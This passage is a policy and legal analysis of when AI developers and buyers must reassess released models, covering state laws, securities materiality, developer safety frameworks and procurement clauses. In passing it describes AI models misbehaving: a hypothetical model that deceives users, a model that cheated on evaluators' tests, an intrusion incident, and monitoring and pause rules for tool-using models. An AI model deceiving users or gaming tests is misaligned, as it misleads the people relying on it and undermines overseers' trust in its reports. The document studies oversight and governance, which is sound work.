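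Colorado kept the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but changed its meaning. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it now covers a deliberate change that results in a material change to, for example, the system's intended or advertised use. If a vendor adapts a tool that ranks shop assistants so that it can rank accountants, the change probably qualifies. Routine retraining for the same jobs is less likely to qualify, even if it makes the results less fair.

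The consequences are also lighter. The developer must notify the organisations that use its system within a reasonable time, and must do the same for "material updates" and for changes to the system's limitations or risk mitigation. Routine retraining might therefore count as a material update and require notice. A notice gives customers a reason to check the system, but this provision does not itself require the developer to reassess it.

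According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, a company also becomes a developer under the new act if it makes an intentional and substantial modification to another company's technology that brings the technology within the act's scope. The company must then supply the documentation and notices itself.

Colorado's attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027 that include guidance on "materially influence", according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The act does not define the phrase, which helps determine whether a company's technology is covered. Developers in California have no official guidance on "substantially modified".

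### "Material" in securities law

US courts have interpreted "material" for decades in cases about what companies must tell investors. The leading test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court also described this as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

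The Court applied this test to securities fraud in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), where a company had denied being in merger talks. When an event might not happen, courts must weigh its probability against its likely magnitude. The Court rejected a simpler rule under which merger talks become material only once the companies agree in principle on price and structure.

*Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011) is closer to the problem of new information about AI models. The maker of a cold remedy argued that reports it had received of users losing their sense of smell were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that cut-off, but added that the mere existence of such reports does not make them material, and that their source, content and context also matter. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not dismiss a worrying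 result on 100 hacking tasks just because the confidence interval included its safety limit.

The securities test works well for SB 53's ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, whose wording resembles that of securities law. It could also help identify a material modification of a safety framework. Raising the hacking score at which extra safeguards apply would change a reasonable reader's understanding of how the developer manages risk, while correcting a typing error would not. The test is much less help in deciding which training runs count towards a compute threshold.

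Courts would also have to decide whose judgement determines what is material. Securities law protects investors, who decide how to vote or whether to trade. SB 53 names no equivalent group, though its findings refer to informing the government and the public. A test for what a company must disclose does not necessarily determine when it must reassess its product.

### Flexible words and fixed numbers

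The best argument for leaving the terms undefined is that developers keep finding new ways to change a model's abilities, many of which use little training compute. Companies can also plan around fixed numbers, and the numbers become outdated, which is presumably why California reviews the definitions that depend on its 10^26 threshold every year.

Neither the developer nor the attorney general can be sure when a duty begins. A cautious company may publish reports on trivial updates, while a less cautious one may publish none and argue that its changes were insubstantial. SB 53 gives no examples of changes that do or don't count, so a court would have none to consult if it had to settle a dispute.

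In securities law, the flexible term "material" has become clearer over time through many lawsuits, including those brought by private investors. By contrast, only California's attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and New York's act does not create a right for private parties to sue. Courts may issue few judgments on these laws for years, so developers' own definitions could become the standard because nobody challenges them in court.

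A rule could combine a numerical threshold with judgement. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission accept 5% as a possible starting point for judging whether an accounting error is material, but warn companies not to rely on it alone. A state could presume that a model is substantially modified if its score on a dangerous-capability test rises by a set amount, and still cover smaller changes that defeat an important safeguard. New York's office is well placed to try this because it can revise its rules as testing methods improve.

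### New information about an unchanged model

Suppose researchers show that the successor to Model M deceives its users, and the developer has not changed that model since release. None of the three frontier-model laws requires a new transparency report because of this finding, since the developer is not deploying a new or substantially modified version. The finding might be reportable if it amounts to a critical safety incident, but most research results will not amount to one.

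The finding can still limit what the developer says. If the developer has claimed that the model does not deceive users, it cannot safely repeat the claim after reading credible evidence to the contrary. All three laws protect statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and that defence would be much weaker for the repeated claim. But the laws do not expressly require the developer to correct the original statement or repeat its tests.

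A developer may also have promised in its framework to reassess a model when important new evidence appears. A developer that breaks this promise can face a civil penalty in California or New York, even though neither state requires the promise.

Colorado's new act also requires change notices only when the developer changes something. If a vendor learns that its recruitment tool undervalues foreign degrees and adds a warning to the documentation, it has changed the stated limitations and must notify its customers. The notice rule does not appear to apply if the vendor learns this but changes nothing. The 2024 act would have covered this case. If a developer's own testing showed that its system had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, the developer would have had 90 days to inform the attorney general and known users, even if the system had not changed.

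## Triggers in developers' own safety frameworks

The US frontier-model laws leave so much to developers that a company's own safety framework largely determines whether it has to reassess a released model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, once based its testing schedule partly on a numerical threshold. It replaced that framework in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework in August.

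### Fourfold effective compute

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records the older triggers. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, such as further fine-tuning and better tools.

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the training method:

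effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same performance with half the FLOPs, each FLOP counts double toward effective compute. A developer that triples both its compute and its efficiency therefore increases its effective compute ninefold.

Suppose Model M's developer trains it further with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, using a method twice as efficient as the original one. The new training counts as 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Adding the original 5 × 10^25 brings the total to 2 × 10^26, four times the original figure, although physical compute has grown only 2.5-fold. Without the efficiency gain, the developer would need 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP of further training to reach the trigger. That is nine times what another company could use to modify Model M before passing the EU's one-third threshold.

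The customer's fine-tune of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would fall far short of the fourfold trigger. Even with a method 100 times as efficient, it would add only 1% to Model M's effective compute. The trigger was designed to determine when a developer runs its own tests, and it is no better than the EU's fraction at detecting a small fine-tune that changes behaviour.

Efficiency is also hard to measure. A developer can estimate it by comparing how much compute the old and new methods need to reach the same test score, but the estimate can depend on the test. If the developer in the example estimated a gain of 1.5 instead of 2, effective compute would rise by a factor of 3.25, and no assessment would be due.

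The time limit was originally three months, and Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model attempt a task several times and taking the best result. Anthropic extended the limit to six months because the shorter one had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. The longer limit carries a risk, since a released model can improve a good deal in six months, but rushed tests can also miss dangerous abilities.

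### What replaced the numbers

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks at an acceptable level (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). The February 2026 rewrite of the policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's main stated reason for the change is that a developer that paused alone might leave AI development to companies with weaker protections.

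That reason explains the weaker promise on safeguards, but not the loss of a compute trigger. The policy's comments on testing are more relevant to the compute trigger. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold. It came to regard fixed lists of controls as too rigid, and prefers a reasoned argument about risk.

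The version of July 2026 relies on a regular report and a few events:

| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models | Every 3 to 6 months |
| It releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of the new model's risks | On release |
| It determines that a model in internal use could pose misalignment or automated-research risks well above those it has analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days |
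| It changes safeguards described in a Risk Report | An account of noteworthy changes | Usually in the next Risk Report |
| An incident, outside research or better elicitation casts doubt on a released model | No separate analysis | In the next Risk Report, if relevant |

Anthropic had already used a comparison with an earlier model as a trigger when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every future model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for AI research, and considered the necessary assessments more subjective than it would like. It is easier to judge whether a model is more capable than the last one than whether it has reached an absolute level of danger.

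If Model M's developer had adopted these rules, the paper on Model M's deceptive behaviour would not require a separate analysis. Each Risk Report describes the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication, a gap Anthropic introduced so that its staff would not have to incorporate recent changes at short notice. If the paper came out the day after that date, the rules would allow the developer to leave it for the next report, up to six months after the current one. The public might then wait about seven months for the developer's response.

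In a Risk Report, Anthropic must review whether its earlier decisions to deploy certain models internally still appear reasonable in light of "noteworthy new information", a phrase the policy uses only once. The policy does not require a similar review of decisions to release models to the public, although the regular report must assess the risks of every model still publicly deployed.

Anthropic's experts draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve it and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic publishes a redacted version and must acknowledge each redaction.

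The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish a decision that a new model is *not* significantly more capable. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls on interpreting the policy, and so presumably makes this decision too.

### A threshold met by forecast

One capability threshold still uses effective compute. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation. Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year.

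In July 2026, the company narrowed this threshold so that a constant pace no longer counts, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI tools. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the following month's Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. With the ninefold baseline, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

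On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that Anthropic was uncertain but did not consider that model to have met the threshold.

A trigger based on expectations can apply earlier than one based on results. As Zinner points out, benchmark scores can confirm faster progress only after the research behind the new models has taken place. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the forecasts it had seen, and the filing does not specify which future models the company means. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone not following the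 share sale could easily have missed the determination.

It is unclear what the determination requires for models already on sale. The 30-day rule applies when Anthropic finds that it has a riskier model in internal use, and an expectation about future models is not such a finding. The policy also requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. Read literally, the policy could leave this review optional if the company has crossed the threshold but no single model has. That would be strange, because half of the test is the pace of progress, which is a property of the company's research as a whole, and no single model could meet that half. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications and will report further.

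### OpenAI's rules after the summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could create new risks of severe harm. A model's level in an area, such as High or Critical for cybersecurity, helps determine the safeguards it needs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch, so publication is tied to releases rather than to later discoveries. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided the overall level of risk does not increase.

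Astra is an example of a capability result acting as a trigger under this framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined from preliminary evidence that the unreleased model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it immediately began to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company concluded after further evaluations that Astra had reached that level. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI published its conclusion on 1 September, 25 days after the first determination, but the stricter monitoring did not have to wait for it. The same approach would suit released models. A developer could restrict a risky feature when it first had credible evidence and finish the full assessment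 later.

The intrusion into Hugging Face led to a review as well. OpenAI promised to take its findings to two internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee, under the framework. It then changed its rules in several steps:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| After the July intrusion | OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters where they could run code or use tools with internet access, then checked each workload before restarting it |
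| By 18 August | It required monitoring of all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September | It promised outside organisations access to evaluate its models during development and after release |
| By 18 November | It required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to external use |

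Under the August rules described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring system pages staff if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to pause, whereas some rules require a developer to act only once it has grounds to believe something is wrong. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their outputs.

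These rules also replace a compute figure with a named model. "At least as capable as Sol" is a clear enough standard for OpenAI, which has the test results. A model that matches Sol would be covered regardless of how much compute it used, and a less capable one would not. Outsiders would find this standard harder to check than a FLOP count, especially for models that OpenAI never releases.

Most of the changes concern training and internal use, where the intrusion began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. A model already released to customers has no later stage to enter, so these reviews can't trigger a reassessment of Sol. A reassessment depends on monitoring, which OpenAI now applies in most internal and external settings, and on evidence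 from other people.

The outside evaluations OpenAI has promised could supply some of that evidence. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists what evaluators may examine, including dangerous capabilities, critical safeguards and serious cases of misalignment. The work could take weeks or months. Giving evaluators access does not by itself oblige OpenAI to reassess a model when they report a bad result, but it would make it hard to dismiss the result on the grounds that they lacked the right tools.

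OpenAI is less clear about who would decide. The company writes that its determinations "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group, with oversight by the board committee, but this leaves open which decisions they review. In August, OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team that had monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Splitting the work could bring in more expertise, but it also raises the risk that one group notices a warning sign and assumes another is dealing with it.

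### When a successor gets a worse rating

In July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions, as "very low" for Claude Opus 5. In September, it gave the successor, Opus 5.5, a higher risk rating of "low".

Whether Opus 5's rating still holds depends on why the two models' ratings differ. The older rating can stand if Opus 5.5 picked up a bad tendency from new training data, but it is out of date if Anthropic developed a better test that would also have caught something in Opus 5. The ratings could also differ because of how the models are used, for instance if customers or staff gave the newer model access to more sensitive systems. Opus 5 would then be affected only if people used it in the same way. Readers cannot tell from the two labels which explanation is correct.

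Anthropic's policy does not expressly require the company to apply a worse finding about a new model to its predecessor. It mentions discussing how a new model's capabilities and tendencies "affect or change prior analyses", but only as an example of what a separate analysis of that model might include. A new public model triggers this analysis only if it is more capable than its predecessors, so one that is much less trustworthy but no more capable would not. For a model in internal use, the trigger is greater risk, so a much less trustworthy model could meet it without being more capable.

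The regular Risk Report is a partial safeguard, because it must cover Opus 5 for as long as the model is publicly deployed. Anthropic may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. This saves work, but it could hide whether the older model shares the newer one's problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates its misalignment analysis on Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2" and covers other models in a separate section.

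In that report, Anthropic treats its experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. By the same reasoning, a bad finding on a new model should count as some evidence about the earlier ones. This second inference is weaker if tendencies change suddenly as models grow, a possibility the report includes among its limitations.

A simple calculation shows how much a finding of this kind can matter. Suppose Model M's developer finds a deceptive tendency in the successor and thinks there is a 50% chance that it comes from training data both models share, in which case Model M has it too. Model M passed its original test, but that test misses the tendency half the time. The probability that Model M has the tendency is then:

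(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

The clean result lowers the probability from a half to a third, which is still far too high to ignore. Running the new test on Model M would take little effort compared with a full assessment and would probably resolve the uncertainty. The EU Code is clearer than Anthropic's policy on this point, since it lists improved test methods as an example of grounds for an update.

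On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had a High rating. OpenAI made that model available the same day to every customer in its programme for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Releasing the older model more widely is reasonable if the Critical rating reflects skills that only the new model has. If the rating partly reflects better methods of drawing out a model's skills, OpenAI would need to try those methods on GPT-5.6 Cyber before relying on its High rating.

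### Whether a developer can avoid its own trigger

A developer that writes its own trigger can word it so that it seldom applies, or change it when it is about to apply. Anthropic's record gives some support to this worry. The company doubled its testing interval soon after missing it. It also narrowed its research threshold, and a month later published a report from whose figures METR later calculated that the acceleration was just below the limit. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle and argues that the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

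Developers can reply that nobody else has the information to set a good trigger. Outsiders don't know how much compute a company used last month, what its unreleased models can do or how its staff use them. Fixed numbers can also work poorly as triggers, as Anthropic found with its three-month interval. And triggers that a company controls are sometimes met. Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold four months after narrowing it, based on a forecast. The declaration came nine days before its shares were due to begin trading, according to the date in Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. The sale may have encouraged the disclosure, since a company selling shares has to warn investors about material risks, but it also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid alarming them.

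The reply is right about the information but does not justify leaving the decision to the developer alone. After METR read the unredacted report, it recalculated the acceleration and concluded that the public version understated it. An outsider with enough access can therefore test the developer's judgement, even if only the developer could have collected the data.

About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its safety policy, but not whether its conclusions were correct. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had considered whether a new model was "significantly more capable" without checking its answer. It would help if the developer also recorded each decision that a trigger did *not* apply, with reasons, and showed the record to a reviewer who can see the test results. The developer would still control the trigger's definition but would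 have to justify how it applied that definition.

### When a framework becomes enforceable

Anthropic's board can approve changes to the company's voluntary policy after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new version as late as the day it takes effect.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and makes the commitments in it enforceable. Anthropic cited this as one of the law's merits when it endorsed the bill, noting that developers would face monetary penalties if they broke those commitments. New York's law will have the same effect once it applies.

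A company's best-known safety document may not be the one that is legally enforceable. Anthropic's policy refers to separate compliance frameworks for laws such as SB 53. The policy's promise of a Risk Report every three to six months is therefore probably enforceable under SB 53 only if the compliance framework repeats it or incorporates the policy. In a list reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin describes the compliance framework as weaker than the policy and says it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, Anthropic could miss the policy's 30-day deadline for a dangerous internal model without breaking its compliance framework.

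OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework. In August 2026, the company added a link there to its article on the Hugging Face incident, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. The link does not commit OpenAI to reassess a model after another incident.

A legally enforceable promise may still be hard to enforce if it is vague. If a framework required a report every six months, California's attorney general could prove a breach by showing that a report was late. A duty that begins when the developer "determines" that a model is significantly more capable is much harder to enforce, because a developer that never makes the determination can argue that the duty never began. Goals are even weaker than such duties. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the safety goals in Anthropic's public roadmap are not hard commitments, so missing one would embarrass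 the company but not necessarily break a promise.

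## Contract terms on model changes and new risk findings

Customers usually cannot enforce a developer's safety framework, so they have to rely on their contracts. Many have also assessed the model themselves. A bank that builds a service on Model M will normally test the model on its own tasks and data, and those results can become outdated when the developer changes or withdraws the model.

### Fixed versions, moving names and retirement

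Developers that sell access through an API often give each version of a model its own identifier. Customers can "pin" a version by writing its identifier into their software, so that they keep getting that version. Developers may also offer a general name, or alias, that points to the version they recommend. When a developer points the alias to another version, every customer using the alias switches to that version without changing any code.

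Pinning keeps a model's weights the same, but the developer may still change the safety filters or tools around them. Pinning also works only until the developer retires the version. Customers who have downloaded a model's weights can keep them indefinitely, but the developer may not know who these customers are and so cannot easily warn them about a flaw.

OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT and Codex on 14 October 2026, and named GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement in Codex. Suppose a software company had assessed GPT-5.5 before letting it write code for a payment system. After the switch, some of that work is still valid and some is not:

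| Part of the old assessment | What the company has to do for Sol |
|---|---|
| Description of the task and the harm that bad code could cause | Reuse it, after checking whether Sol can do things that add new risks |
| Accuracy on the company's own coding tasks | Run the tests again |
| Instructions and settings tuned for GPT-5.5 | Adjust them for Sol before testing |
| Checks on the code, such as automated tests and human review | Test whether they still catch mistakes |
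| Limits on the files and systems the model can reach | Test whether Sol respects them, and tighten them if necessary |

The company has to compare accuracy task by task. Suppose GPT-5.5 passed 450 of the company's 500 tasks and Sol passed 460. Sol looks slightly better, but it might have failed 20 tasks that GPT-5.5 passed, while passing 30 that GPT-5.5 failed. If those 20 involve refunds, the company has a new problem that the overall scores don't show.

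The checks on the code need particular attention because Sol cheated so often in METR's tests. A company that accepts code whenever it passes automated tests would need to find out how often Sol's code passes without doing the job properly, which it cannot learn from GPT-5.5's results.

Sol was already on sale in July, so customers could test it well before October. A contract that guaranteed such an overlap would protect customers when a developer wants to replace a model on the day its successor comes out.

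### The EU's model clauses for public buyers

The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) are a template that public bodies can attach to a contract. The clauses are voluntary and do not represent the Commission's official position. A separate light version covers AI that is not high-risk, according to the Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page.

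The high-risk version largely copies the AI Act's definition of substantial modification, but judges the change against the requirements in the contract. A city that buys a recruitment tool on these terms can therefore require a new conformity assessment now, although the Act's high-risk duties for such tools don't start until December 2027. The supplier does the assessment itself. The city may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The city pays for the audit and a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs, but owes no fee if the audit finds a breach.

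The duty to repeat the assessment applies when the system is "Substantially Modified by the Supplier". If the tool runs on Model M and Model M's developer updates the model, the supplier could argue that it has not modified the system. The city could reply that the supplier chose a component that others can change, and that the system must meet the contract's requirements throughout the term no matter who changes it. Adding a sentence to the contract that covers changes by subcontractors and model developers would settle the point.

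The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) treated any change that affected compliance or altered the intended purpose as a substantial modification. The 2025 version exempts changes that the supplier foresaw or planned in its initial conformity assessment, so a city using it should read that assessment before signing.

The template requires no notice before a change and gives the buyer no right to refuse one. Its definition of the AI system includes "any new versions thereof", so a new version falls under the same contract. If an audit finds defects, the city sets a reasonable period for correcting them, and a supplier that misses it is in default. The consequences of default depend on the main contract because, as Sanchez-Graells points out in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the clauses contain no conditions on liability, acceptance or payment.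 The city would have to add a right to keep the old version or leave the contract without penalty.

### Three versions of a US clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing contracts for federal agencies, wrote its own clause on large language models in 2026. The background includes two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets policy for agencies. M-25-21 covers the use of AI and requires impact assessments, and M-25-22 covers its acquisition. An agency that has assessed a model needs to know when a contractor replaces it, because the assessment will then describe a model the agency no longer uses.

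The first draft, from March, gave agencies the best opportunity to retest. According to the consultancy Winvale, it would have required a contractor to provide the old and new models side by side before replacing the old one, for at least 30 days if the revision was major and for 15 days if it was minor. An agency could have given both models the same tasks and compared the results.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the June draft's two main deadlines for giving notice of changes. A contractor had to give 30 days' written notice of a planned material change, such as replacing the model or its developer. If it identified a change that materially increased bias, weakened safety guardrails or made the output less accurate, it had to report the change within seven days. The report had to explain how the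 contractor had evaluated the change and what new limitations it had found.

If these terms had covered the switch from GPT-5.5 to Sol, the contractor would have had to give notice by 14 September. Thirty days include about 21 working days, roughly the time that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most model evaluations. An agency could run one round of tests in that time, but would have little time left to fix any problems it found. Notice is also much less useful if the agency cannot try the new model until the day of the switch.

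The June draft could also have delayed safety improvements. It required 30 days' notice before any planned change to comply with a foreign law. If Model M's developer reassessed the model under the EU AI Act and decided to add a safeguard, a US contractor might have had to announce the change a month before making it. The word "planned" probably exempted emergency repairs, but an explicit exception for urgent safety fixes would have been clearer.

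GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when an agency buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data go directly into the model or come out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, GSA has promised formal rulemaking with another round of public comments, so the terms may change again.

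| Terms | What the supplier must tell the buyer | Deadline | New tests | Ways to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU model clauses, 2025 | Updated documents after a substantial modification, and each new version of the risk documentation | "Without delay" for the risk documentation | New assessment by the supplier, audit by the buyer | Default if the supplier does not correct defects in time |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Change of service provider | 30 days ahead | Old and new models side by side for 30 or 15 days | Termination for breaking the rules on bias |
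| GSA draft, June 2026 | Planned material changes, and changes that weaken safety or performance | 30 days ahead, and 7 days after identification | The government's own assessments | Suspension until the contractor fixes the problem, or termination after written notice |
| GSA final clause | Material changes, material violations and security incidents | 72 hours for violations and incidents | The government's own automated assessments | Suspension at any time |

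The final clause still requires contractors to report material changes. The June deadlines come from a draft that GSA has replaced, so contractors should take the deadline from the clause in their own contract.

The government's strongest protection is its right to test the model and suspend its use. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* lists bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors the government chooses among the subjects of these tests. The government can suspend use even if the model has not changed, so an agency could do so after reading the paper on Model M's deceptive behaviour. But suspension leaves the agency without the service, and the agency cannot return to an older model that the developer has retired. If the government terminates a contract for cause, the contractor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the value of the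 affected order.

### Getting the information from the model's developer

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the federal government, told GSA that the major model developers will not negotiate their standard terms. A contractor that builds on someone else's model often learns of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition therefore wanted the duty to report changes to cover only those the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover.

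The Business Software Alliance (2026) also objected that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to model developers. Its members include OpenAI, which could agree to such requirements for its own models. Both groups have an interest in lighter duties, but a small contractor with little bargaining power would have difficulty getting a developer to accept these requirements.

GSA partly accepted the objection in the final clause. The June draft passed duties on to four kinds of company, including the model's developer, but the final clause passes them only to subcontractors that handle government data. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors remain responsible even when they do not control the model, and they may depend on its provider for information about changes. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding Requirements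 for Government Contractors* (2026) had advised contractors to get a contractual right to advance notice from that provider.

The coalition proposed instead that GSA negotiate terms with the leading developers itself and give contractors a list of accepted models. This looks like the better solution, because the federal government has far more bargaining power than most of its contractors. One agreement could set a notice period and an overlap between old and new versions for every model on the list.

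### Written agreements under Article 25(4)

In the EU, Article 25(4) of the AI Act gives companies that build high-risk systems more leverage. The provider and any third party that supplies a component must have a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Because the duty applies to both sides, a model developer that supplies the vendor of a recruitment tool cannot simply refuse to make an agreement. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

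Article 25(4) does not mention updates, notice periods or retirement. The agreement has to cover whatever the vendor needs, and a vendor whose tool runs on Model M clearly needs to know when Model M changes, because it may have to repeat its conformity assessment. A useful agreement could require the developer to:

- give notice before changing or retiring the version the vendor uses
- keep that version available while the vendor tests the new one
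- describe the change and supply the relevant test results
- report incidents and risk findings that affect the vendor's use.

The notice period should depend on how long the vendor's assessment takes. If testing takes six weeks and corrections another four, the vendor would need at least ten weeks' notice, with access to the new model from the start. With only 30 days' notice, the vendor would have to either switch to a model it has not finished assessing or suspend its tool.

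Developers can reasonably object to long overlaps between versions, because every old version they keep running uses computing capacity and has to be secured. An old version may also contain a flaw that the new one fixes. The agreement could let the developer withdraw a dangerous version immediately but require the full notice period when it retires a version for commercial reasons.

The vendor may still have little influence over the details, since a large developer can offer every customer the same written terms. The Act lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model contract terms for these agreements, and terms on updates and retirement would especially help small vendors. Vendors have reason to negotiate such terms before the high-risk duties begin, because contracts signed earlier may still be in force then.

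### New findings about an unchanged model

Most of these terms apply only when the model changes. When researchers publish the paper on Model M's deceptive behaviour, the developer has no new version to announce or describe in release notes. A customer that has pinned its version may even take the lack of notices to mean that its assessment is still valid.

The EU model clauses come closest to requiring a warning. The supplier must regularly review its risk management throughout the contract and consider any new risks found in monitoring data. It must also give the buyer every new version of the risk documentation without delay. If the supplier of a recruitment tool learned that Model M ranks applicants with foreign degrees too low and added this to its risk file, it would have to send the city the updated file even though nobody had modified the tool. If the supplier has reason to think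 that the tool breaches the contract, it must correct the problem immediately and inform the city.

This duty applies to the city's supplier, which may not be the model's developer. It covers only risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that better design or adequate technical information could reasonably reduce. The supplier makes the initial decision on whether a finding belongs in its file.

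GSA's June draft might have covered some findings indirectly. It required the model to be "truthful" when answering factual questions and required the contractor to report any known breach of the clause within 72 hours. The contractor might therefore have had to report credible evidence that an unchanged model gave deceptive answers. The government could also have requested existing documents on the model's known biases and limitations, but it would have had to know when to ask.

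The final clause requires only "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer accurately, and the 72-hour period starts when the contractor has actual knowledge of a material violation. If researchers later find that the model deceives people, that alone probably does not put a contractor that made those efforts in violation. The change is fair to contractors, since no current model is always truthful, but it removes a possible route for warnings.

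Neither the EU template nor GSA's clause directly requires a model developer that is not a party to the contract to pass on a new finding. Article 53 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by requiring providers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation for downstream companies up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, so a serious newly discovered limitation arguably makes it out of date. But updating the documentation does not necessarily alert the companies that rely on it, and the article sets no deadline in days.

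An Article 25(4) agreement could include a duty to warn. If Model M's developer concludes that it must update its Model Report because of a risk relevant to the vendor's use, it might promise to notify the vendor within five business days. The Code already requires the developer to decide whether an update is needed, so the extra work would be small. Tying notice to that decision would also mean that customers don't receive every weak claim about the model.

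A warning can also help attackers. If the finding is a reliable way around Model M's filter for hacking requests, sending the details to thousands of customers would soon make the method public. The developer could first tell customers which uses are affected and what precautions to take, and release the technical details after repairing the filter. After the first notice, vendors could restrict a feature or add human review while they reassess their own products.
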